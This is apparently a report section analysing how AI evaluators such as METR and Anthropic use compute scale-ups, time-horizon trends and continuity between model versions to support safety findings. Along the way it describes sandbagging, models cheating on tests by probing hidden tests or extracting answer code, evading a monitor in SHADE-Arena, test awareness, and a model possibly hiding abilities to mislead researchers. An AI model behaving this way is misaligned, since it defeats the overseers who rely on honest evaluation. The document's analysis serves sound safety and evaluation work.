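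The result looks weaker when compared with GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 had come out about three months earlier with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Growth at the seven-month rate would have raised that to 3 hours 4 minutes, and growth at the four-month rate to 3 hours 50 minutes. Codex-Max fell short of both. It could still be on trend because GPT-5 was already above the seven-month line, so a small gain was enough to keep Codex-Max above it. Evaluators who call a model "on-trend" should say whether they are comparing it with the fitted line or with the previous model.

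METR had some evidence that the small gain was real. When it dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizons of GPT-5 and Codex-Max both rose by about 28%, so the faults had not held back the newer model more than the older one. The task suite also had room for a much higher score. METR calculated the horizon of a hypothetical agent that matched the best real model on each task, and got about 10 hours. This overstates what any single model could achieve, since it picks the luckiest result on every task, but it shows that a large jump would have been visible.

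Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, was harder to rule out. METR thought that a model like Codex-Max could fairly easily recognise one of METR's tasks as a test. METR examined 81 transcripts in which the model's reasoning was visible. A second model monitored some of them, and people read the others. The monitor flagged seven runs, and human reviewers found that all seven were false alarms. In earlier work, the same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. These results are only weak evidence against sandbagging, because the sample was small and a model might sandbag without mentioning it in its reasoning.

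METR gave more weight to an argument from training. OpenAI knew how much effective compute had grown since earlier models, and experience with those models indicated how much capabilities should improve as a result. OpenAI told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with this trend. If Codex-Max was hiding much greater abilities, they would be well beyond what its training should have produced. A model with only the expected abilities would also be less capable of sophisticated deception. METR thought Codex-Max's 80% time horizon was unlikely to exceed two hours, so it was still unreliable on long tasks.

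This argument is useful because it does not depend on how the model behaves during a test, and a model cannot change the number of operations used to train it. METR had other evidence of a modest gain, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and two long programming projects. Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had. But a model that holds back on one test could hold back on all of these tests.

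The published assurance is still a loose check. It gives no figure for the scale-up, though OpenAI shared some further details privately. By the rough formula above, the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes corresponds to a scale-up of about 1.3 since GPT-5, and the top of METR's confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, corresponds to about 3.9. If raw compute grows about fourfold a year and better methods contribute another factor of six, effective compute grows 24-fold a year, or 2.2-fold in three months, which would predict a horizon of just under 4 hours. OpenAI could have called the result "consistent" with any of these figures. The assurance is useful evidence against a huge amount of hidden ability, but not against a true horizon twice as long as the measured one.

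The independence of the expected score also depends on how OpenAI calculated effective compute. If the company counted operations and measured multipliers by loss, the model could not have influenced the result. If it inferred effective compute partly from benchmark scores, a model that underperformed on those benchmarks would have lowered both the expected and measured scores, and the two would have matched anyway. The expected score would also be too low if earlier models had been holding back, because that would lower the whole trend. This is less likely because METR knew of no cases in which widely used earlier models had tried to hide general programming ability.

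METR did not verify OpenAI's assurance. Its finding that the model was on trend, which was also the starting point for a six-month projection, therefore combines its own measurement with an explanation it took on trust. If OpenAI's statement turned out to be wrong, the measurement would still stand, but the argument that the model was not sandbagging would lose its best support.

### The Mythos Preview jump

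Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in spring 2026, scored well above the trend. An outside forecaster titled an analysis of the jump *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. Anthropic attributed the gains that it could identify to human research. In interviews with Anthropic, the people involved confirmed that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

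The outside analysis listed a scale-up in training compute as another likely factor. It also cited speculation by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining in particular. These suggestions are consistent with Anthropic's account. Anthropic was addressing whether AI had sped up its research, and a company can make a discovery without AI's help and then use it in an unusually large training run.

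A scale-up figure would have shown how much of the jump came from size. If Mythos Preview represented eight months of progress at the average rates above, effective compute would have grown about 8.3-fold since the previous model, compared with the 1.7-fold expected over two months. If methods improved at their usual pace, Anthropic would have needed about six times as much raw compute. If raw compute instead grew at its usual pace, by a factor of about 1.3, the new methods would have had to cut the compute needed by a factor of more than six. Even a rough figure from Anthropic would have distinguished between these cases, and a scale-up of around 3 would have pointed to a mixture.

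Distinguishing the two cases would require a figure for raw compute, because effective compute increases by a factor of about 8.3 in both. For Codex-Max, METR needed a figure for effective compute instead. It wanted to know whether the model's total ability fitted its training, and a raw figure would have missed any improvement in methods. An evaluator who asks for both figures can answer either question.

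A raw compute figure would have helped readers judge whether the next models would improve at the same pace. A one-off increase in compute should produce a step, after which progress returns to roughly its old rate from a higher level. Better research is more likely to produce a lasting change in slope, although a single discovery could also cause a step. The figure could not have shown whether people or AI had found the new methods, but Anthropic's interviews were evidence on that point.

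Later models provide a partial test. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos with no change in the rate of progress. That explanation no longer fitted once METR published scores in November that included unreleased models. dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a substantial jump at Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope, matched the data quite well. With so few models, it is hard to distinguish a jump from a change of slope in a trend plotted against date. Such a trend also mixes models of different sizes. dprkay tried to deal with this by plotting only the largest family at each date, but plotting scores against compute would have been more direct.

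### Whether compute growth explains Anthropic's faster progress

METR got a much closer look at Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal benchmark scores, staffing and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate.

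The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The choice of models can affect the estimate because the index estimates benchmark difficulty and model ability together. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

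A faster date trend could mean that Anthropic had begun to enlarge its training runs more quickly. Bot Mutiny and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, both report that METR was confident this was not the cause. An outsider with only the scores could not have reached that conclusion, but METR had figures for training compute in each domain, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, and could see whether compute growth had sped up along with the scores.

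Even imprecise compute data would be enough, as the average rates above show. Capability scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the rate of improvement means squaring the yearly growth factor, from 24 to 576. The numbers in this table are illustrative and not Anthropic's.

| Case | Raw compute, growth per year | Gain from methods per year | Effective compute, growth per year |
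|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rate | 4× | 6× | 24× |
| Twice the rate, with all the extra from compute | 96× | 6× | 576× |
| Twice the rate, with all the extra from methods | 4× | 144× | 576× |

Anyone who had seen the company's records could tell fourfold growth from 96-fold growth. At METR's lower acceleration estimate of 1.4, raw compute would still need to grow about 14-fold a year to account for the faster progress. The required growth would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary rate only near 1.1, where it is 5.5-fold and there is little acceleration to explain. This may be why METR could be confident about compute while unsure about much else.

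The last row also shows that methods have to speed up more than the overall rate does. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, estimates that compute multipliers would have to grow about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the pace on their own. Going from a gain of 6 to 144 is a 2.8-fold increase on a logarithmic scale, which is within that range.

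Ruling out training compute leaves several other explanations. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced its start in late 2025. The cause matters for forecasts and for Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy's threshold for dramatically accelerated progress requires a doubling plausibly due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The public cannot check METR's reasons for crediting AI because they are among the passages Anthropic redacted.

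One rival explanation concerns a different use of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. If AI helps them to produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model, borrowed from Greenblatt, in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

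If research compute grows in step with the boost that AI gives to labour, labour accounts for only 55% of the extra progress on a log scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44% as AI's direct contribution, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. The argument is based on an incentive rather than a record of what Anthropic did. But it shows that a developer's statement about "compute growth" can be true of training runs and still omit a large increase in the research compute used to develop them.

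*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) offers another explanation. OpenAI's models had a similar break in their trend in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and its rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but their progress sped up by about the same factor in late 2025. On this reading, each company has sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration is mostly the same improvement that OpenAI made earlier.

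This would be compatible with steady growth in total training compute, since a company can move part of a fixed budget from pretraining to reinforcement learning and gain more capability from it. Compute figures for each stage would help test this explanation. If Anthropic's spending on reinforcement learning rose sharply just before its scores did, the explanation would be much better supported. If the shift happened much earlier, or was too small, METR's explanation would look more plausible. METR had the breakdown needed to check this, but outsiders do not. The two explanations differ less over late 2025, where METR also thought that factors other than AI had contributed, than over the continued fast progress in 2026.

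### When the score is too uncertain to place

All these comparisons need a reasonably stable score, but by 2026 task suites were running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In January of that year, the leading model on METR's suite was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 5 hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 12 hours. These point estimates imply a doubling time of two months. However, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so the real gain could have been almost nothing or more than three and a half doublings.

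An interval of that width covers more than a year of progress at the four-month rate, so a model could be well ahead of the date trend and no one could tell. A compute trend has the same problem, since knowing the scale-up precisely helps little if the score it should explain could be off by a factor of five. METR found that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated too, so AECI is also affected.

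Cheating made it even harder to place GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test in June 2026, on a capability trend. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests contained, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffold.

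The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most. Cheating had been a much smaller problem with Codex-Max, where counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes.

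METR fell back on the long-term trend and OpenAI's other benchmark scores, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That is a sensible guess, but it is somewhat circular, because the evaluator is supposed to be checking the model against the trend, and the trend could not have shown whether the model was a real exception.

Compute would have been better evidence here because it is independent of the disputed runs. By the rough formula, going from GPT-5's horizon to 11.3 hours takes a tenfold increase in effective compute, and going to 270 hours takes nearly a thousandfold. Both figures are very approximate, because METR changed its task suite between the two models and nobody knows whether the formula holds at such lengths. At the average growth rate, effective compute would have increased about 14-fold in the ten months between the models. A credible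 statement from OpenAI that the increase was closer to tenfold than to a thousandfold would have favoured the lowest estimate, even if the stated figure was wrong by a factor of three.

### How token budgets distort both trends

Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens a model may use per attempt, which limits its test-time compute, the computation it uses during the test. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the effect of raising this cap.

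The institute estimated models' 80% time horizons on a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks. The horizon at the current frontier was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. About 8% of the tasks were solvable only with 10 million tokens or more.

A token cap distorts estimates of long-task ability the most because longer tasks need more tokens. In AISI's cybersecurity data and METR's software data, a model needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A low cap barely affects the short tasks but cuts off the long ones, so the evaluator records failures that may only mean the model ran out of tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

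The token budget affects the slope of a date trend as well as its height, because newer models make better use of a large budget. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, while older models gained less. For models from the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper with the higher budget. An evaluator who kept the old cap for consistency would therefore have underestimated how fast frontier models were improving. Raising the cap only for new models would overstate progress, because some of the apparent improvement would come from the larger budget.

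A compute trend has the same weakness. If a cap hides part of what the most heavily trained models can do, extra training compute will appear to bring smaller gains than it really does. The evaluator will then expect too little from the next model and may mistake a suspiciously low score for a normal one. To avoid this, AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores at several budgets, which also shows whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

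The effect varies by type of work. It is strongest where a model can check its own progress, such as by running code. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The effect also seems to have been small for Codex-Max, which gained little from the largest budgets. METR allowed that model 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any earlier evaluation, so a tight budget probably does not explain its small improvement over GPT-5.

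## When a finding about one model carries over to the next

When developers and evaluators apply a finding about one model to its successor, they rely on a continuity argument with three premises:

1. The earlier model is safe, according to a thorough assessment or long experience of its use.
2. The new model differs from it by a small and known amount of training.
3. Differences of that size have not produced large jumps before.

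If all three are true, the finding probably still holds for the new model. Each premise needs different information about training.

| Premise | Information that supports it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier model is safe | Which checkpoint the evaluators tested, and whether the new model descends from it | The finding may belong to a different checkpoint |
| The difference is small and known | Scale-up in raw and effective compute at each stage; whether the models share a base | Some important changes use almost no compute |
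| Such differences have not produced jumps | Scale-ups and scores of earlier models; scores of checkpoints during training | There are few past cases, and some scores may be wrong |

Findings about capabilities carry over to the next model better than findings about behaviour. Capability usually rises fairly smoothly with effective compute, so if a model can't carry out a long cyberattack, a slightly scaled-up successor probably can't either. A model's goals and honesty don't follow a comparable curve as compute increases, and a short round of fine-tuning can change both.

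### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Opus 4

A detailed public example is the *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions by the model itself that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic's evidence included capability tests, monitoring of the model's use inside the company, and an alignment audit, which looks for harmful goals and behaviour.

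An appendix added the continuity argument, with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the earlier model. The public had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and researchers inside and outside Anthropic had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in it. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4 differed from Sonnet 3.7 "to a moderate degree in several ways", but not enough for a dramatic change in capabilities or reasoning style. Anthropic gave reviewers a rough estimate of the effective compute scale-up but removed it from the public version.

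Findings about Sonnet 3.7 supported several parts of the case. Sonnet 3.7 had been poor at scheming subtly when testers tried to make it do so, so Anthropic thought Opus 4 was unlikely to hide scheming throughout its testing. Sonnet 3.7 had also behaved much the same in real use as in tests, which gave some hope that Opus 4 would too. And because Sonnet 3.7 ran and graded some of Opus 4's tests, its good record was a reason to trust those results.

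The case against sandbagging also relied on continuity with earlier models. Opus 4 often made mistakes on long tasks, as they had. If it was faking these mistakes, models must have gone very quickly from being truly unreliable to being reliable and both able and inclined to fake unreliability. Anthropic wrote that without earlier models of similar design and scale, it would have worried more and wanted more evidence from inside the network.

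Direct comparisons of the two models only partly fit this picture. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one without making a monitor suspicious. When the monitor could read the models' reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 11% of the time and Opus 4 never did, because it kept mentioning the secret task. When their reasoning was hidden, Opus 4 succeeded 26% of the time and Sonnet 3.7 succeeded 16% of the time. Both rates are low, but no one could have predicted from a single scale-up figure that Opus 4 would do worse than Sonnet 3.7 on one version of the test and better on the other.

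### METR's request for the compute calculation

METR began its official review on August 20, 2025, with access to the unredacted text. It asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions and then followed up on five points, including how the effective compute scale-up between models was calculated.

Anthropic at first supplied a little extra information about its method, and later explained how it had estimated the compute multipliers. It also told METR whether Opus 4's final score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was consistent with extrapolations from early in reinforcement learning. METR did not publish the multipliers or the result of that comparison.

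The multipliers help show how large the step is from one model to the next, and METR had good reason to ask how Anthropic had calculated them, since the choice of method can change the answer severalfold. In the SWE-bench comparison, if early checkpoints predicted the final score, that skill did not change abruptly during the rest of the run. A final score far below the prediction might have meant that the model was hiding some of its ability. But the comparison covers only one kind of work, which is possibly unrepresentative. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few weeks later, it expected SWE-bench Verified to resemble tasks that the model had trained on directly.

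METR could not verify the effective compute estimates directly, but still gave them weight. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4 was very low and, based on redacted information, that the risk from Opus 4.1, a later version, was also very low. It had urged Anthropic to tell readers how it had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. In response, Anthropic disclosed in the final version that it had shared a scale-up estimate with METR, but did not give the number.

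METR said these were the only redactions whose content was material to its assessment, but it thought they were appropriate. Releasing the details could plausibly have helped Anthropic's competitors. The redactions leave the public relying on METR's interpretation of a figure that METR had to accept from Anthropic.

It is hard to say how much of the conclusion would hold if that figure were wrong. METR complained that the pilot report did not make clear how much its conclusion relied on the continuity argument compared with evaluation results and informal testing. Most of the case for Opus 4 would probably hold, because Anthropic had tested that model directly and at length, but the case for Opus 4.1 depended more on the comparison.

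Another of METR's five questions showed that a developer may not know its own training well enough. Anthropic first said that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the pilot report. Such pressure, which compute figures would not reveal, can teach a model to hide its thinking.

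### How the conclusion reached Opus 4.1

The pilot report lists thirteen claims that its conclusion depends on, with examples of what would call each into doubt. A later model is covered if all of them still hold. Four of the claims lead to tests that use information about training or the pace of progress:

- The new model should have had less than five times the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at tasks) of the previous covered model in significant use. Its pretraining gains should also be smaller than a fivefold increase in compute would bring.
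- Its reasoning ability should not have improved by as much as three months of progress at the early-2025 pace, measured from Opus 4.
- Its capabilities should not be dramatically lower than its scale, its training method and its own earlier checkpoints would suggest.
- Anthropic should repeat at least part of the alignment audit. It makes an exception for small "patches" that use less than 5% of the earlier model's fine-tuning compute, if it expects no change in alignment.

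A model that fails one of these tests is not necessarily dangerous, but the old conclusion no longer covers it without further investigation.

Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at the factor of five, which is fairly generous. By the rough formula for time horizons, a fivefold increase in effective compute would triple the length of task that a model can complete. If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, the average rate used above, a fivefold increase takes about six months, so the three-month limit on reasoning ability would usually apply first.

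Anthropic reviewed all thirteen claims for Opus 4.1. For six of them, such as those about security, it said only that the release changed nothing. It ran a lightweight audit because the way it had built Opus 4.1 should make the model behave much like Opus 4. Opus 4.1 showed no increase in capability on SHADE-Arena. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* says that the company also ran an abridged set of other safety tests because the improvements were incremental. On the fivefold limit, the public text says only that Opus 4.1 was a moderate improvement and that Anthropic had redacted some details. METR saw those details, agreed that the conclusion covered Opus 4.1, and rated both the reasoning and the information as sufficient.

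Anthropic did not extend the conclusion to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models were more aware of being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring, and Sonnet 4.5 also had additional capabilities. Test awareness was the only reason Anthropic gave for Haiku 4.5, so a rule based on compute alone might have extended the conclusion to that model.

### The argument in Anthropic's 2026 reports

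Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) applies the argument to the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reasoned that if its earlier models had been pursuing dangerous goals, their wide use should have produced warning signs. It thought Opus 4.6 was similar enough in training and capabilities for the same to be true of it.

The February report is more explicit about the limits of this reasoning. Anthropic says the reasoning can't show in advance that all future models are safe, because it requires experience with a predecessor that had similar training and was not dramatically less capable. Someone could also change a model's goals by poisoning its training data, without any visible change in its capabilities or in Anthropic's methods. A misaligned model might also behave well for months to avoid being caught, although Anthropic considered this very unlikely at current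 levels of ability.

The fivefold limits stayed the same, but Anthropic changed other items on the list. It added a test of the model's capacity for subtle harmful action, and treats a SHADE-Arena score above 60% as clear reason for concern. It also dropped the requirement that no other major AI developer use Claude at scale, an omission METR considered a significant issue. In the February report, Anthropic expects some other frontier developers to use Opus 4.6, so the model might have failed the old requirement immediately.

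The same report mentions that Anthropic had scaled up reinforcement learning "by a large factor", but gives neither the number nor the starting point. If the increase since Opus 4.5 was fivefold or more, Opus 4.6 would have exceeded the limit Anthropic sets for successor models. Anthropic ran a new alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, so it did not rely on continuity alone. Still, readers will find it hard to judge the claim that the two models had similar training without the number.

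The argument also appears in a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR, which had more information, reviewed two versions of that report. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 11 version, METR judged the changes in scale and training significant enough that the behaviour of Opus 4.5 could not provide strong assurance about the alignment of Opus 4.6. It wanted empirical evidence, such as earlier experiments in which similar changes had made little difference to alignment, and did not consider Anthropic's record of past releases a substitute.

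In its review of the March 3 version, METR called the changes only "plausibly significant enough" and no longer asked for experiments. METR says it edited some passages because Anthropic had partly resolved a disagreement, but it doesn't say whether this passage was one of them. During Anthropic's publication review, METR also reworded one point to reveal less about the changes in scale and training. In both reviews, METR classed its objection as minor, meaning the objection was very unlikely to affect the main conclusion.

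Public data could not have settled the disagreement. The gap between the measured time horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 corresponds, by the rough formula, to a 3.5-fold increase in effective compute, but the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone is consistent with anything from 1.1-fold to about 40-fold. METR also saw signs that behaviour had changed. While measuring the horizons, it found cheating in 5 Opus 4.5 runs and 19 Opus 4.6 runs, though the comparison is rough because it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models.

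METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. In its summary of the two reviews, METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that record. In reviewing the February report's section on automated research, METR also agreed that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and relied on later evidence, including its own evaluations. Such evidence is better than continuity because it concerns the new model itself, but evidence from public use comes too late to inform the release decision.

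### Where the argument can fail

The fivefold limit applies to the increase since the last covered model, so increases below the limit can add up. Three fourfold increases in a row, for example, would make a 64-fold increase, which by the rough formula would lengthen the time horizon about 18 times. The limit on reasoning ability prevents this because it is always measured from the same model. Periodic reassessment also helps. Anthropic rated sabotage risk as very low for Opus 4 in 2025 and for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By August it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the company's second full assessment.

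The limit can also miss a large change within a single step. A developer could increase both pretraining and reinforcement learning fourfold without reaching the limit for either. Counting episodes also leaves out their length. If each episode runs to ten times as many tokens, the compute for reinforcement learning rises about tenfold even if the number of episodes stays the same.

A finding about one model may not carry over to another, even if they share a base model. An evaluator who knew only that o3 reportedly had the same base as GPT-4o might have applied GPT-4o's results to o3 and missed one of the largest capability jumps of the period. A model's lineage therefore has to include post-training and the compute for each stage.

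A little training can change a model's behaviour. In February, Anthropic reported on two lightly fine-tuned variants of its models. Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5 for national-security customers, cooperated with apparent misuse significantly more often than Sonnet 4.5, in some cases more than Anthropic had intended. A version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests showed modest increases in measures of self-preservation, deception and sabotage-related intent, though all remained very low. Anthropic assumed that the capability evidence from the parent models still applied, and retested only behaviour. That seems sensible, and the changes it found show that the behavioural tests needed repeating.

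New tools can make a model more capable without further training. METR thought it plausible that a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over a thousand attempts, could make Opus 4 reliable on many hour-long software tasks. It doubted that this would create a sabotage risk, because such scaffolds are costly and impractical and sabotage would require much harder tasks. But for a model closer to a dangerous level of capability, a finding that holds with ordinary tools might not hold with better ones.

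The record of past models could be misleading if a model hid its abilities. Anthropic argued that a misaligned model would have few reasons to hide its general ability, since unreliable models get less access and fewer opportunities. METR disagreed, arguing that such a model might do so to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a future scale-up. There is no evidence that any model has done this, but if one did, the steps between models would look smaller and smoother than they were.

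### "Incremental development" and its circular definition

METR has applied a version of the continuity argument to future models. After evaluating GPT-5 in August 2025, it concluded that further "incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or AI that can acquire resources, maintain them and evade shutdown on its own.

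Development counted as incremental if a model's capability gain over GPT-5 was no greater than GPT-5's gain over OpenAI's o3, and if there were no meaningful risk-relevant changes to its architecture or affordances (the tools and access it has). Because gains are measured from GPT-5, a series of small steps can't add up to a large gain and still count as incremental. The second condition covers changes that use little compute. In November, METR decided that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max met both conditions.

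In a footnote to that evaluation, METR criticised its own definition as circular. The finding about GPT-5 was meant to give assurance about the next stage of development in advance, but nobody can know whether a planned training run is "incremental" until the run is over and someone has measured the result. If the new model turns out to be far more capable, the finding still isn't wrong, because it never applied to that model. A safety finding that excludes every surprise in this way gives a developer little help in deciding whether to begin a run.

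The definition also depends on accurate measurement. If poor elicitation or sandbagging hides part of a new model's ability, the step looks smaller than it is, and evaluators may wrongly extend the old finding. Even the permitted step is hard to measure. On the original scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the gain from o3 to GPT-5 corresponds to about a 2.3-fold increase in effective compute. On the public index, the two models are only one point apart, or about 1.2-fold. Codex-Max's gain, about 1.3-fold by the rough formula, would be well within a 2.3-fold limit but slightly over a 1.2-fold one.

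METR wrote that such findings should ideally be defined by inputs, such as calendar time or a scale-up in compute, and that it would do this from then on. Its six-month forecast for Codex-Max was already defined this way. This is an improvement because later models can prove the forecast wrong. However, METR quantified only the time period and did not say how large a compute scale-up would invalidate the forecast.

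Anthropic's fivefold limit is more precise but only partly based on inputs. A developer can count planned reinforcement learning episodes before a run starts. Pretraining "gains equivalent to" a fivefold scale-up depend partly on how the run turns out, though small experiments can estimate them in advance. Limits on inputs are also imperfect, because the same amount of compute can produce more or less capability than it did last time. It makes sense to use an input limit to decide beforehand whether an old finding should apply, and then to test the finished model to see whether it does.

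### Similar models under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the continuity argument a formal role. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. It allows them to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model on a particular systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

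The reference model must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the Code appeared. Read strictly, this stops a developer from building a long chain of models in which each is compared only with the one before. The developer also needs sufficient visibility into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations. The Code assumes developers have this visibility into their own models. For another company's model, access to all the information needed for a full evaluation, including the weights, is enough.

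Three conditions must then hold. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The developer must also know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances or mitigations that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. If information about the reference model is incomplete, the developer must leave a wider safety margin.

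The Code's provision is stricter than Anthropic's approach in one respect: it is mainly for models that are no more capable than the reference model, while Anthropic's conclusion could cover a model with moderate improvements. In early 2026, Opus 4.6 would have had trouble qualifying with Opus 4.5 as its reference. A smaller or cheaper version of an existing model would have a better chance.

The Code has weaker requirements on training history. The characteristics it lists do not include compute or lineage, so a developer could compare two models without calculating the scale-up between them. Under the benchmark condition, as under METR's first definition of incremental development, a model that underperforms on the benchmarks therefore looks more similar to its predecessor than it is. A scale-up figure would provide a check on this, as it did for Codex-Max.

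Under the provision, a developer does not have to bring in external evaluators for a model that qualifies. The developer judges from its own knowledge whether the two models are similar enough, and outsiders have less opportunity to discover if they are not.

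## Which checkpoint was tested and how it differs from the released model

Evaluators often test a different checkpoint from the one the developer releases, so even findings about a single model may need to be extrapolated from one checkpoint to another. Usually only days or weeks of training separate the two. But developers may still be fixing serious faults in that time, which can make a test result out of date before anyone reads it.

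### Why evaluators test unfinished models

Outside testing takes time, and developers rarely delay a release for it. OpenAI told METR on 11 November 2025 which checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final, and published the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) on 18 November. An evaluator who waited for the final weights would have had seven days, barely enough for a full time-horizon measurement.

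Starting on an earlier checkpoint gives the evaluator more time to test and the developer time to fix any problems found. Developers' own testing staff face the same deadlines. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that, under time pressure, it used the model to debug the software for testing it. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

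The disadvantage is that the model can still change after the test, and different changes move the results in different directions.

| Change after the test | Likely difference in the released model |
|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | Higher scores on the skills it targets, sometimes lower scores elsewhere |
| Safety training | Better behaviour and more refusals, which lower scores on dangerous tasks even if the ability remains |
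| Longer context | Higher scores on long tasks, little change on short ones |
| New tools or a better scaffold | Higher scores with the same weights |
| Bug fixes | Usually higher scores, since most bugs get in the model's way; lower if the bug made a task easier |
| Filters outside the model | Fewer harmful answers reach users, while the model's own ability stays the same |

Some of these effects are large. An experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on a test of speeding up code. Filters matter most for particular subjects. Anthropic reports in its Claude Opus 4 system card that new safeguards raised the overall rate of harmless responses only from 98.43% to 98.76%, but blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic reran the biology prompts.

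Tests of an early checkpoint therefore tend to understate what the released model can do and overstate how badly it behaves, though late training can also damage a skill or introduce a new fault.

### Ten days with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR published an unusually precise record of its access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | METR gets access to an early checkpoint |
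| 5 November | METR gets a version of it with visible reasoning, and sends OpenAI the assurance checklist |
| 7 November | METR gets access to a second checkpoint |
| 10 November | OpenAI answers the most critical parts of the checklist |
| 11 November | METR learns that the second checkpoint is final |
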